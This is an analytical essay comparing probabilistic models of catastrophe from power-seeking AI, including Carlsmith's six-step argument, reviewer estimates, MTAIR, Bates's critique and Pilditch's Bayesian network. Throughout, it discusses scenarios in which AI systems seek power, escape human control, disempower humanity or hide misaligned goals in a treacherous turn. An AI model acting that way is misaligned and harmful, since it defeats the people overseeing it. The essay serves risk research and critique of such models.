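The tree also describes a single AI project. Baum and colleagues suggest studying several projects, since avoiding a catastrophe might require that none of their systems cause one. If ten developers each launched a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Developers who use similar methods would share many faults, which would lower this figure but make a fault in one system likely to appear in the others.

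## Carlsmith's six-step argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He estimates how likely it is that by 2070 people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems, with permanent and disastrous results. His argument is similar to Barrett and Baum's, but he assigns a probability to each step, whereas they gave none for their six conditions.

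Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining and keeping power would let them do. He calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Unlike the fault tree, his argument doesn't require an AI that improves itself.

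| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
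| High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that incentives are weak, because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work that seems to need a planner. On alignment difficulty, he thinks developers who train AI by rewarding good behaviour have little direct control over its objectives, but he also expects testing to reveal many problems before deployment. He puts disempowerment below even odds because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control.

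Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he published no new figures for the steps. Doubling either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to 80% would by itself raise the estimate above 10%. The catastrophe step is already at 95%, so raising it could add little.

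Modest changes to several steps can together change the total a lot. With low-end and high-end figures for the steps, Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he found that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A reader who thinks APS systems are now certain to arrive by 2070 can set the first step to 100%, which gives 7.9% if nothing else changes. But Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty should probably change too, because it allows for 50 years of progress and an early arrival would leave less time.

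### Assuming the earlier steps

Each probability in the chain is conditional on all the steps before it, so multiplying them gives the joint probability of all six, as multiplying table entries does in a Bayesian network. Multiplying gives the wrong answer if a reader instead treats each step as a separate question about the future. For example, someone who shares all of Carlsmith's views but is asked only whether AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 should answer 5.4%, not 40%, because in most futures an earlier step fails. Answering all six questions this way produces the right-hand column of the table. Multiplying that column counts the doubt about timelines six times and gives about one in 38,000, which is nearly 2,000 times too low.

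A more likely mistake, even for careful readers, is to assume that the earlier steps have happened without revising their other beliefs to match. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that high-impact failures do not occur, partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. If the failures occur anyway, the response was evidently not good enough. The probability of the next step should take this into account, because it is evidence about the governments and companies that would then have to prevent disempowerment. Carlsmith warns that people may find this kind of updating hard to imagine, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are.

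### Reviewers and forecasters

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the twelve that the reviewers agreed to make public. Nine of the reviewers gave a figure for every step. The last row shows the median answers of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, whom the company Good Judgment surveyed later.

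| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
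| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Of the other three, Nate Soares put the overall risk above 77%, David Wallace at 2% and an anonymous computer scientist below 0.001%. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate is about three million times David Thorstad's. Averaging probabilities that far apart would hide most of the information in the reviews, but the steps help show where the reviewers disagree. For example, Eli Lifland agrees with Carlsmith on timelines and catastrophe, but his overall risk estimate is six times as high, mainly because he thinks alignment difficulty and disempowerment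 are about twice as likely.

The superforecasters give a 42% chance that the first three steps all hold, twice Carlsmith's figure. But if those steps do hold, their medians imply only a 0.5% chance that catastrophe follows, against his 25%. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith says he moved only somewhat towards the forecasters, because their written arguments did not persuade him and their record on such distant questions is less established. He also regards the last step as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill may not help much.

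In two rows, the product of the steps doesn't match the stated total. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44% rather than his stated 65%, and the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2% rather than 1%. Some of the superforecasters' gap could come from using medians, because the person with the median answer on one step need not have the median answer on another. That can't explain Kokotajlo's gap, since his figures come from one person. He worried that a chain with many steps biases the answer downwards, and his own chain does give a lower probability than his direct judgement.

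### Turning the spread into a distribution

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project rebuilt the argument as an influence diagram of about 150 elements in the program Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six steps, select those of any reviewer, and compare the results.

The model can also replace each single probability with a distribution that represents disagreement among the reviewers. It converts their answers on a step to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and fits a bell curve with the same variance, centred on the median of the reviewers the user has chosen. It then draws a random value for each step, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution of probabilities of catastrophe shows how far an expert's answer might be from the median.

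MTAIR's published results give a median of 9.15% among the reviewers. They also include a curve for the spread of expert opinion, which has a median below 1% and about a tenth of its probability above 15%. MTAIR doesn't explain why the two medians differ.

The larger figure seems to be a product of medians. If we leave out Ben Levinstein, whose review Carlsmith added only in July 2023, and count the 95% that Soares gave for alignment difficulty, the reviewers' medians for the six steps are 65%, 80%, 60%, 64%, 57% and 80%. Their product is 9.1%. The smaller figure is the median of many random products, which can be much lower. One very low draw makes the product tiny, and a high draw on another step cannot compensate because no probability exceeds 100%. Very low draws are common because the data include answers as low as 0.1% and 0.5%, and these draws probably account for most of the gap.

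Neither figure is the middle of what the reviewers themselves concluded. The median of their twelve overall estimates is about 2.75%.

The model also lets users combine the six steps with what MTAIR calls outside views, which judge the argument by the track record or general plausibility of similar arguments. For instance, past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, as have many long-range predictions about technology. But one could also argue that AI might displace humans through intelligence, as humans displaced other species. Users turn such considerations into a probability and decide how much weight to give it relative to the six-step estimate. If the steps gave 5% and the outside view 1%, the weighted average would be 4% with the steps counting three times as much, and 3% with equal weights. Participants in an MTAIR workshop favoured equal weights. The weights are a matter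 of judgement, like everything else in the model, but writing them down separates doubts about a particular step from a general distrust of long arguments about the future.

The workshop also found problems with the steps themselves. One step requires a trillion dollars of damage, which a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure might not cause. Another problem is that alignment can be difficult in Carlsmith's sense even if some careful developers succeed at it, so estimates of high-impact failures have to average over worlds in which safe AI systems help with defence and worlds in which none exist.

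### Does uncertainty lower the risk?

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, argues that most people overestimate the risk because they ignore their uncertainty about the steps. Bates asked people interested in AI risk for probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes someone invents artificial general intelligence. The average answers of the 42 respondents multiply to 18.7%. Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and he summarised all 5,000 as a risk of 1.6%. Open Philanthropy later awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000 in a contest, noting that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

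A chain of two steps shows where the low figure comes from. Suppose each step has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, we think the two values equally likely, and learning one step's probability would tell us nothing about the other's. The product is then 0.01 a quarter of the time, 0.09 half of the time and 0.81 a quarter of the time. Its median is 9%, but its mean is 25%, the same as if we had assigned 0.5 to each step. For any number of steps, the mean of the product equals the product of the means when the inputs are independent, however uncertain they are.

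The apparent fall in risk reverses if one turns the question around. Suppose instead that both steps have to go right for humanity to survive. The median chance of survival is then 9%, and the same uncertainty seems to have raised the median risk from 75% to 91%. The mean risk is 75% with or without the uncertainty. In MTAIR's model, widening the distributions around Carlsmith's own figures likewise lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75% and leaves the mean almost unchanged. (The mean falls very slightly because the model holds the median of each step fixed, not its mean.)

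Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, not an ordinary mean or a median. He converts each product to odds, averages their logarithms, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives great weight to very small products. The ordinary mean of his 5,000 products should be close to 18.7%, by the rule above. Bates puts it at "perhaps around 15%", and a commenter in the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* gives 9.65%. With 5,000 draws, chance can't explain either shortfall, and neither Bates nor the commenter gives a reason for it.

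Which summary to use depends on its purpose. The same commenter proposed a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds is about 9%, which implies refusing the bet. Someone who accepted many such bets would make money, so the ordinary mean is the right guide to action. Another commenter pointed out that there are decent arguments for using the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's forecasts into one. Bates's survey does consist of different people's forecasts, but his essay goes on to describe the products as possible worlds we might live in, and the ordinary mean is correct for a probability spread over possible worlds.

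Bates took his method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when reasonable guesses suggest there should be many. The method does change the answer there, because we can infer little about the chance of there being no civilisations from the average number. Bates borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of none, so seeing none is no surprise. With catastrophe, the quantity being averaged is a probability, so the average is already the chance we want. If a coin toss decides between certain catastrophe and perfect safety, the average probability of catastrophe is 50%, and so is the chance that it happens.

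Bates cares more about the distribution than about the 1.6%, and his argument about the distribution is stronger. If the risk might be either negligible or very high, and the two cases call for different policies, the value of information about which one holds could be large, as long as decision makers can get it before they have to choose. A 10% risk might mean an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance that disaster is nearly certain. A decision maker who can't learn which case holds, and whose options would work equally well in each, should act the same way under both descriptions.

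### Steps that rise and fall together

So far the steps have been independent. Go back to the two with probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9, and suppose now that they always match, because one unknown fact settles both. The product is 0.01 half of the time and 0.81 the other half, so its mean is 41% instead of 25%. In general, for uncertain probabilities *x* and *y*,

mean of *xy* = (mean of *x*) × (mean of *y*) + covariance of *x* and *y*

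where the covariance measures how far the two vary together. In this example it is 0.16.

Conditioning the second step on the first gives the same answer. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, the chance that we are in the world where both probabilities are 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the probability of both steps happening is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Leaving the second step at 0.5 would ignore the evidence from the first.

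Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers answered every question. Multiplying their average answers for the six steps gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers and then averaging the nine results gives 11.2%, twice as much, because reviewers who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's answers account for nearly three-quarters of the 11.2%. Some of this correlation could reflect temperament, but some of it is reasonable, because someone who expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly has a reason to think both that alignment is hard and that people will fail to stop a takeover.

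Bates and MTAIR draw each step independently, so a single draw can combine Thorstad's view of alignment difficulty with Kokotajlo's view of disempowerment. Averaging the reviewers' totals instead assumes that one of them is right about everything. With two experts, this choice moved Baum and colleagues' result only from 26% to 31%, but it matters more with longer chains and wider disagreement. The truth presumably lies between the two assumptions. Bates calls his method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and MTAIR acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero.

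### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, named the mistakes that make estimates from long chains of probabilities too low. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump needed to pass to win the Republican nomination and assigned 50% to each, for a total chance of less than 2%. Trump had passed four by the time Yudkowsky wrote. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

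A single surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 2% probability do happen. The comparison with the markets is more informative because it shows how much four successes should have changed the forecast for the remaining stages. If there were even odds that all six stages had a probability of 0.9 or that all six had 0.1, each stage taken alone would still have a 50% chance. But the chance of passing all six would be 27%, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two would be 81%, not far from the market price.

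The first mistake on Yudkowsky's list is failing to update. Another is reluctance to give high conditional probabilities, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* presents as a particular danger for people who have read about overconfidence. A market price of 75% for Trump's nomination implied roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that the party convention would then accept him. Either number might sound rash on its own. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step can't give more than 51% to a three-step argument, 26% to a six-step one or 11% to a ten-step one, such as a published argument about the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2043. The forecaster's answer therefore depends partly on how many steps the argument is divided into.

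Defaulting to 50% when evidence is lacking has a similar effect. Someone who has no idea about any of six steps and puts 50% on each gets a total of 1.6%, but might well have said 50% if asked directly about the conclusion. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related point about a different model, in which several layers of safety stand between humanity and an AI catastrophe. He argues that, for someone who is indifferent between the possibilities, the way the layers depend on one another makes catastrophe more likely than it first seems.

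Carlsmith discusses these biases, and adds that the conclusion may be true even if some premises are false. For example, an AI that isn't an APS system could seek power, or someone could build an APS system out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. The product is therefore a lower bound on his estimate for power-seeking catastrophes. But he points out that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Some events do need many conditions. Multiplying conditional probabilities follows from the rules of probability, so the objection has to be about how people choose the numbers.

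As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also give about 5%. He concedes that this is a weak test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six steps and had tried to make the versions agree. A better test would give different versions to people who had seen neither. Good Judgment came closer to this when it also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying gave them a different answer from a direct estimate.

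### What has to go right

In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity escapes if any one of them doesn't. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that survival also requires several things to happen, which he lists in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, written as So8res (2022). He thinks a leading organisation must know of a way to use advanced AI that prevents disaster and have time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from false ones under pressure and keep its technology from leaking to less careful developers. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%.

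A list of this kind can mislead in the opposite direction. If survival requires ten things to go right and a forecaster never gives any of them more than 80%, the estimated chance of survival can't exceed 11%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a related error, in which someone adds up slightly inflated probabilities for many routes to an event. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs. If the forecaster overestimates each as 10% and adds them, the total is 100%. According to the essay, people rarely do this sum openly and are more likely to say that the case for something is disjunctive, leaving the listener to imagine a large number.

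Soares anticipates this objection and agrees that his requirements are correlated, which makes the chance of survival higher than the product of their separate probabilities. If humanity turned out to be much more competent than he expects, many of the requirements would be met together. So however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's blocking of private testing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. His confidence therefore depends mainly on this one judgement, and the number of problems he lists adds less to it than it appears to.

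The two framings are equivalent if the probabilities are consistent, because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Carlsmith restated his steps in positive terms and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He and Soares disagree about which safeguards are sufficient, which is also the question behind the undecided gates in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. In Carlsmith's chain, the world counts as safe if alignment turns out not to be much harder than building a misaligned system. Soares's list also requires that a developer use the solution and that nobody less careful get there first. In a review, Lifland likewise argues that focusing on avoiding catastrophe gives too little weight to the number of developers.

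Soares's list also has a gap, as one commenter on his post objected, because it assumes that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger defended this by arguing that human reasoning is so limited that machines could surpass it by a wide margin, as they did at the board game Go. In Carlsmith's chain, the same assumption would put the disempowerment step close to 100%. Carlsmith put it at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

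## A Bayesian network of catastrophe from misaligned AI

Carlsmith's argument is a single chain of propositions. In 2022 Toby Pilditch, who specialises in modelling complex inference and says he is not an AI expert, modelled the same subject as a Bayesian network, using several of Carlsmith's numbers. In a network one proposition can affect several others, so the design of an AI can influence its goals, its power and its ability to escape control.

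### Adding a second cause

Pilditch introduces the method with a toy calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building AGI becomes feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if so. The probability that someone builds AGI is then 24%. He next adds incentive as a second parent, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with an incentive and 5% without one, which gives

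0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168

or about 17%. Pilditch concludes that leaving out incentive had produced an overestimate.

The answer falls because the numbers changed, not because an arrow was added. The original 80% was already an average over worlds with and without an incentive, and the new numbers imply an average of 56%. Someone who still believed the 80%, and accepted the 60% and the 90%, would have to put the chance of building AGI without an incentive at 65%, and the answer would stay at 24%. Adding the parent is useful because it exposes a contradiction between the two sets of beliefs, but it doesn't show which set is closer to the truth.

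### Eleven propositions

The full network starts from five root variables, which have no parents. Pilditch's 2070 values for these variables each have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points.

| Root variable | Probability in 2070 |
|---|---|
| Affordability: there is enough affordable computing power to build AGI | 65% |
| Design: there is a workable AGI design, capable of planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
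| Opacity: the people deploying the AGI can't recognise its dangerous features | 50% |
| Blindness: they don't understand the system they are putting it into well enough to spot misuse | 40% |
| Susceptibility: that system gives an AGI enough "levers" to cause a catastrophe | 20% |

Five intermediate propositions depend on these roots, and two of them also depend on others among the five. Pilditch groups them by analogy with a criminal trial, where a court asks whether the accused had the means, motive and opportunity. He adds existence, because nobody has built the AGI yet, and human incentive, because people would have to build it.

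| Intermediate proposition | Group | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI has the power to cause a catastrophe | Means | Design, susceptibility | 100% if both hold, otherwise 0 |
| It has misaligned goals | Motive | Design, blindness | With a workable design, 80% if people are blind to the system and 60% if not; otherwise 0 |
| It can get round human control | Opportunity | Design, blindness | The same as for misaligned goals |
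| People want to build and deploy it | Human incentive | Opacity, power, goals, control | Between 1% and 80% |
| Someone builds it | Existence | Affordability, design, incentive | If it is affordable and has a workable design, 95% with an incentive and 50% without; otherwise 0 |

The eleventh proposition is the final event, a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AGI. All five intermediate propositions are its parents. The catastrophe can happen only if means, motive, opportunity and existence are all present. Its probability is then 95% if people want to deploy the AGI and 10% if they don't, since someone might still deploy it by mistake or with bad intentions.

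The network needs 73 probabilities, compared with 2,048 entries in a full joint table for eleven yes-or-no variables. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists two obstacles to larger networks, filling in the tables and doing the computation. In this network, 43 of the 73 probabilities are zero because they are for logically impossible combinations, which leaves 30 to estimate.

### Working through it by hand

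Pilditch used software, but the network is small enough to solve with a pocket calculator. With the central values for 2070, a misaligned AGI that can escape control has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.472, given a workable design. If that AGI also has the power to cause a catastrophe and is affordable to build, the chance that someone builds it and a catastrophe follows is 0.395, a figure that comes mostly from the incentive table. The probability of the final event is then

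0.65 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.472 × 0.395 = 0.016

where the first three factors are affordability, design and susceptibility.

Pilditch objects that multiplying probabilities in chains like Carlsmith's assumes each event has a single cause. But this calculation is also a chain of conditional probabilities, and it gives the network's exact answer for these inputs. The network adds a way to work out those conditional probabilities from smaller tables.

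The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Combining the overall probabilities of the five intermediate propositions as if they were independent gives 0.5%, a third of the correct figure. Means, motive, opportunity and existence all require a workable design, so this calculation counts the doubt about the design four times.

### Ten thousand draws for every year

Pilditch runs the network inside a simulation. For each year, a program draws 10,000 random sets of inputs from distributions around that year's values and solves the network for each set. The root probabilities rise in a straight line to their 2070 values and continue at a similar rate to 2100, with wider uncertainty for later dates. The central values in the conditional probability tables are the same every year.

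| Result | By 2043 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI | 5.61% (± 2.65) | 31.55% (± 10.02) | 58.12% (± 11.63) |
| Misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe | | 1.68% (± 1.25) | 6.53% (± 4.32) |
| The same, assuming that AGI exists | | 5.32% (± 3.42) | 11.22% (± 6.86) |

The figures in brackets are one standard deviation, in percentage points. The hand calculation gives 1.58% instead of 1.68%, probably because random draws for inputs close to 0 or 100% can vary much in only one direction. Because a catastrophe requires AGI to exist, the last row is the second row divided by the first.

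Pilditch wrote this for a prize competition and invites the judges to use the upper end of his ranges. That would be a mistake, because the average over the draws already includes cases where the inputs are high.

He also notes that another recent analysis reached a very similar estimate, presumably Bates's 1.6%. The agreement means little, because Bates's figure is not an ordinary average and it assumes that someone has invented AGI, which makes Pilditch's 5.32% the right comparison.

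### What happens when developers see the danger

The incentive node has four parents, so its probability table has 16 rows. In the eight rows where the danger is hidden, the probability that people want to build and deploy the AGI is 80%, whatever the AGI is like. The other eight rows cover cases where people can see the danger.

| What people can see about the AGI | If it could cause a catastrophe | If it could not |
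|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and able to escape control | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned but controllable | 60% | 70% |
| Aligned but able to escape control | 30% | 70% |
| Aligned and controllable | 70% | 80% |

The nine entries of 80% come from Carlsmith's estimate for incentives. Pilditch chose the other seven himself and calls them speculative. Carlsmith's 80% was an overall estimate that already allowed for reasons not to build such systems, but this table uses it as the maximum. Given a workable design, the average probability of an incentive is only 58%.

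The top left entry matters most for the final event. Pilditch sets it at 1%, reasoning that nobody would want an AGI that has the wrong goals and can't be stopped. But in the race models described earlier, some developers go ahead with a system they know is dangerous because a rival might otherwise deploy one first. Raising the entry from 1% to 30% changes the result in three stages.

If an AGI design is misaligned, uncontrollable and powerful, there is an even chance that people can see this, and the probability that they want to deploy it rises from 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 40.5% to 55%. This incentive makes it more likely both that someone builds the AGI and that a catastrophe follows. If the design is affordable, the probability of both is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% with the incentive and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% without it. The average, weighted by the probability of the incentive, rises from 39.5% to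 51.9%. The probability that such a design exists and is affordable is 4.0%, so the probability of the final event rises from 1.58% to 2.07%.

If developers who could see the danger were as keen as those who couldn't, the entry would be 80% and the final probability 2.9%. Pilditch's assumption that they would almost always hold back therefore cuts the risk nearly in half. The 1% entry to the right affects only the probability that someone builds AGI, because an AGI without enough power can't cause a catastrophe in this model.

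### Where the other numbers come from

Pilditch colours each table entry to show whether it follows from logic, draws on published work or is his own placeholder. This is good practice and rare in models of this kind. Going by his explanations, about twelve of the 30 non-zero probabilities are based on published estimates: the two root values of 65%, the nine entries of 80% and the 95% for the final event. One more follows from logic. The remaining 17 are his own judgements, though Carlsmith's discussion informed some of them.

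Some of the published estimates do not match the variables they are assigned to in the network. Carlsmith's 65% for timelines was the probability that it becomes both possible and affordable to build advanced planning systems. Pilditch assigns 65% to affordability and 65% to design, and treats the two as independent, so the chance of both is 42%. If the joint probability were 65%, the chance that someone builds AGI by 2070 would be about 50% instead of 32%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 2.4%. An arrow between the two may also be justified, because cheap computing power makes it easier to try out designs.

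The 95% has a similar problem. Pilditch describes it as in line with Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe once a misaligned AGI is active, but Carlsmith gave 95% for the last step of his chain, where humanity has already lost power for good. Pilditch's AGI is only capable of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. A reader might well give a lower probability that it would do so. If that probability were 40%, the final probability would be 0.7%.

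We can also move each root by one standard deviation while holding everything else at its central value.

| Root variable | Its range | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 6–34% | 0.5–2.7% |
| Opacity | 36–64% | 1.2–2.0% |
| Affordability | 51–79% | 1.2–1.9% |
| Design | 51–79% | 1.2–1.9% |
| Blindness | 26–54% | 1.4–1.7% |

Susceptibility matters most, but its value isn't based on a published estimate, and Pilditch singles it out for further research. He cites arguments that economies are becoming more connected and so more exposed, and others that early accidents or rivalry between countries will break systems up into safer parts. The final probability is directly proportional to susceptibility. Setting susceptibility at 20% also caps the risk. Even if people were certain to build misaligned AGI, be unable to control it and want to deploy it, the probability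 of catastrophe would be only 19%. Someone like Soares, who expects a superintelligence to find a way to win wherever people put it, would reject the cap but could accept much of the rest of the model.

### Steady growth to 2070

Pilditch chose straight lines for the roots to avoid adding further assumptions. He correctly points out that the shape of the path does not affect the 2070 results, because the published estimates fix the end point. The shape does affect the results for earlier years and the probability of an early AGI. Affordability and design must both hold, so when each is at half its 2070 value, the chance of having both is a quarter of its 2070 value. The combined probability therefore rises slowly at first and faster later, even though each root follows a straight line.

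The resulting 5.6% chance of AGI by 2043 looks far too low to many people who work on the subject. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential security gave dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, and the median was 2033. They are a selected group and may define AGI differently, but the gap is too wide for definitions to explain easily. Recent progress has also been uneven. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leaps within a single year in how independently AI systems can work and how much they speed up AI research. If AI helps design its successors, progress in one year speeds up progress in the next, which a straight line can't represent.

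The 5.32% figure treats AGI as certain, but it combines an AGI of unknown date with the 2070 values of opacity, blindness and susceptibility. In the model, all three rise over time and nothing makes alignment easier, so an AGI that arrives in 2035 is safer than one that arrives in 2070. Carlsmith's argument implies the opposite, because an early arrival leaves less time to solve alignment. Pilditch's assumption could be right if the world is becoming more fragile faster than researchers are making AI safe, but he doesn't argue for that, and the assumption seems to be a side effect of which inputs he allowed to change.

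### Years that don't affect one another

Each yearly run is separate, so what happens in 2040 has no effect on the network for 2041. Pilditch acknowledges that this is a simplification. It leads to three problems.

One problem is that each run of the model describes the conditions in a single year and leaves out catastrophes that happened earlier under different conditions. The model's probability of a catastrophe "by" a given date could therefore fall as the date moves later, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. For example, if countries made their infrastructure safer after 2070 and susceptibility halved by 2080, with the other inputs unchanged, the probability of a catastrophe "by 2080" would be half the probability "by 2070". The published results avoid this only because every root keeps rising.

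The model also can't show how risk builds up over time, because nothing in it carries over from one period to the next. Suppose an existing AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the first decade. If each later decade carries the same risk independently, the total over three decades is about 14%. If the outcome always depends on one lasting fact about the AGI's goals, a world that gets through the first decade is safe, and the total stays at 5%.

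The last problem is that, in the network, an accident in one year can't make the danger easier to see in the next. Yet Pilditch often refers to "warning shots" (smaller failures that alert people to the danger) and uses them to justify some of his numbers. Opacity is also a root node, so it has no connection with whether the AGI is misaligned.

If misaligned systems tend to cause early accidents, people would be more likely to recognise the danger when it is real. If opacity were 20% for an AGI that is misaligned and uncontrollable, and higher for others so that the average stayed at 50%, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 would fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. If misaligned systems instead hide their intentions, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, opacity might be 80% for the dangerous ones. With the same average, the probability would rise to 2.4%, three times as high as in the first case, although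 every root node has the same value in both.

Pilditch suggests a dynamic Bayesian network as a remedy, which copies the variables for each period. With yearly copies to 2070, it would have more than 500 variables. A far smaller version, with two or three periods and one arrow from early accidents to people's later understanding, might provide much of the benefit. The strength of that arrow would be hard to estimate, since treacherous turns and warning shots have opposite effects on it.

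### From written arguments to networks

Pilditch chose his eleven propositions himself. The MTAIR project, whose later software model of Carlsmith's argument appeared in the previous section, first tried to map the whole debate. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, based on a literature review and discussions with experts. The map extends an earlier diagram by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

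The map consists of modules, each containing a smaller diagram. Modules on hardware, neuroscience, progress in AI and analogies with human evolution feed into others on how machines might reach human-level ability and how suddenly they might surpass it. These lead to two kinds of failure, one in which a misaligned AI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, and one in which people gradually lose control without anyone seizing it. Research agendas for making AI safe have their own nodes, connected to the disagreements that affect whether those agendas would work.

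The arrows in the MTAIR map show which propositions carry information about which others, and they need not be causal. But the MTAIR team hoped to use the finished model to compare alignment strategies, which would require the arrows leading from each strategy to the outcomes to be causal.

Drawing maps like this by hand takes experts a long time. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, built a system that uses language models to turn a text into a network in two stages. In the first stage, a language model arranges the text's claims in a hierarchy that shows which claims influence which. The program then generates a question for each probability the network needs, including one for every combination of a variable's parents. A person can check the structure before any probabilities are added. In the second stage, the language model answers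 the questions from the text, and the program assembles the answers into a Bayesian network that users can explore on screen.

Meyer applied the system to Carlsmith's report and found that it recovered the main causal chain from capabilities through deployment to catastrophe. Meyer describes the validation as preliminary, and there is no systematic measurement of the system's accuracy. Meyer suggests that the tool might be useful at 70–80% structural accuracy, but this figure is not a measured result.

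The best evidence is about networks that people built by hand. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, whom the thesis describes as experienced in formal logic, each built one from a paper on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each took four to six hours, while the system needed less than two minutes. Their structures agreed closely on the main risks and causes, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points because the paper mostly expresses likelihood in words rather than numbers. For example, a reader could reasonably take a statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean anything from 40% to 70%.

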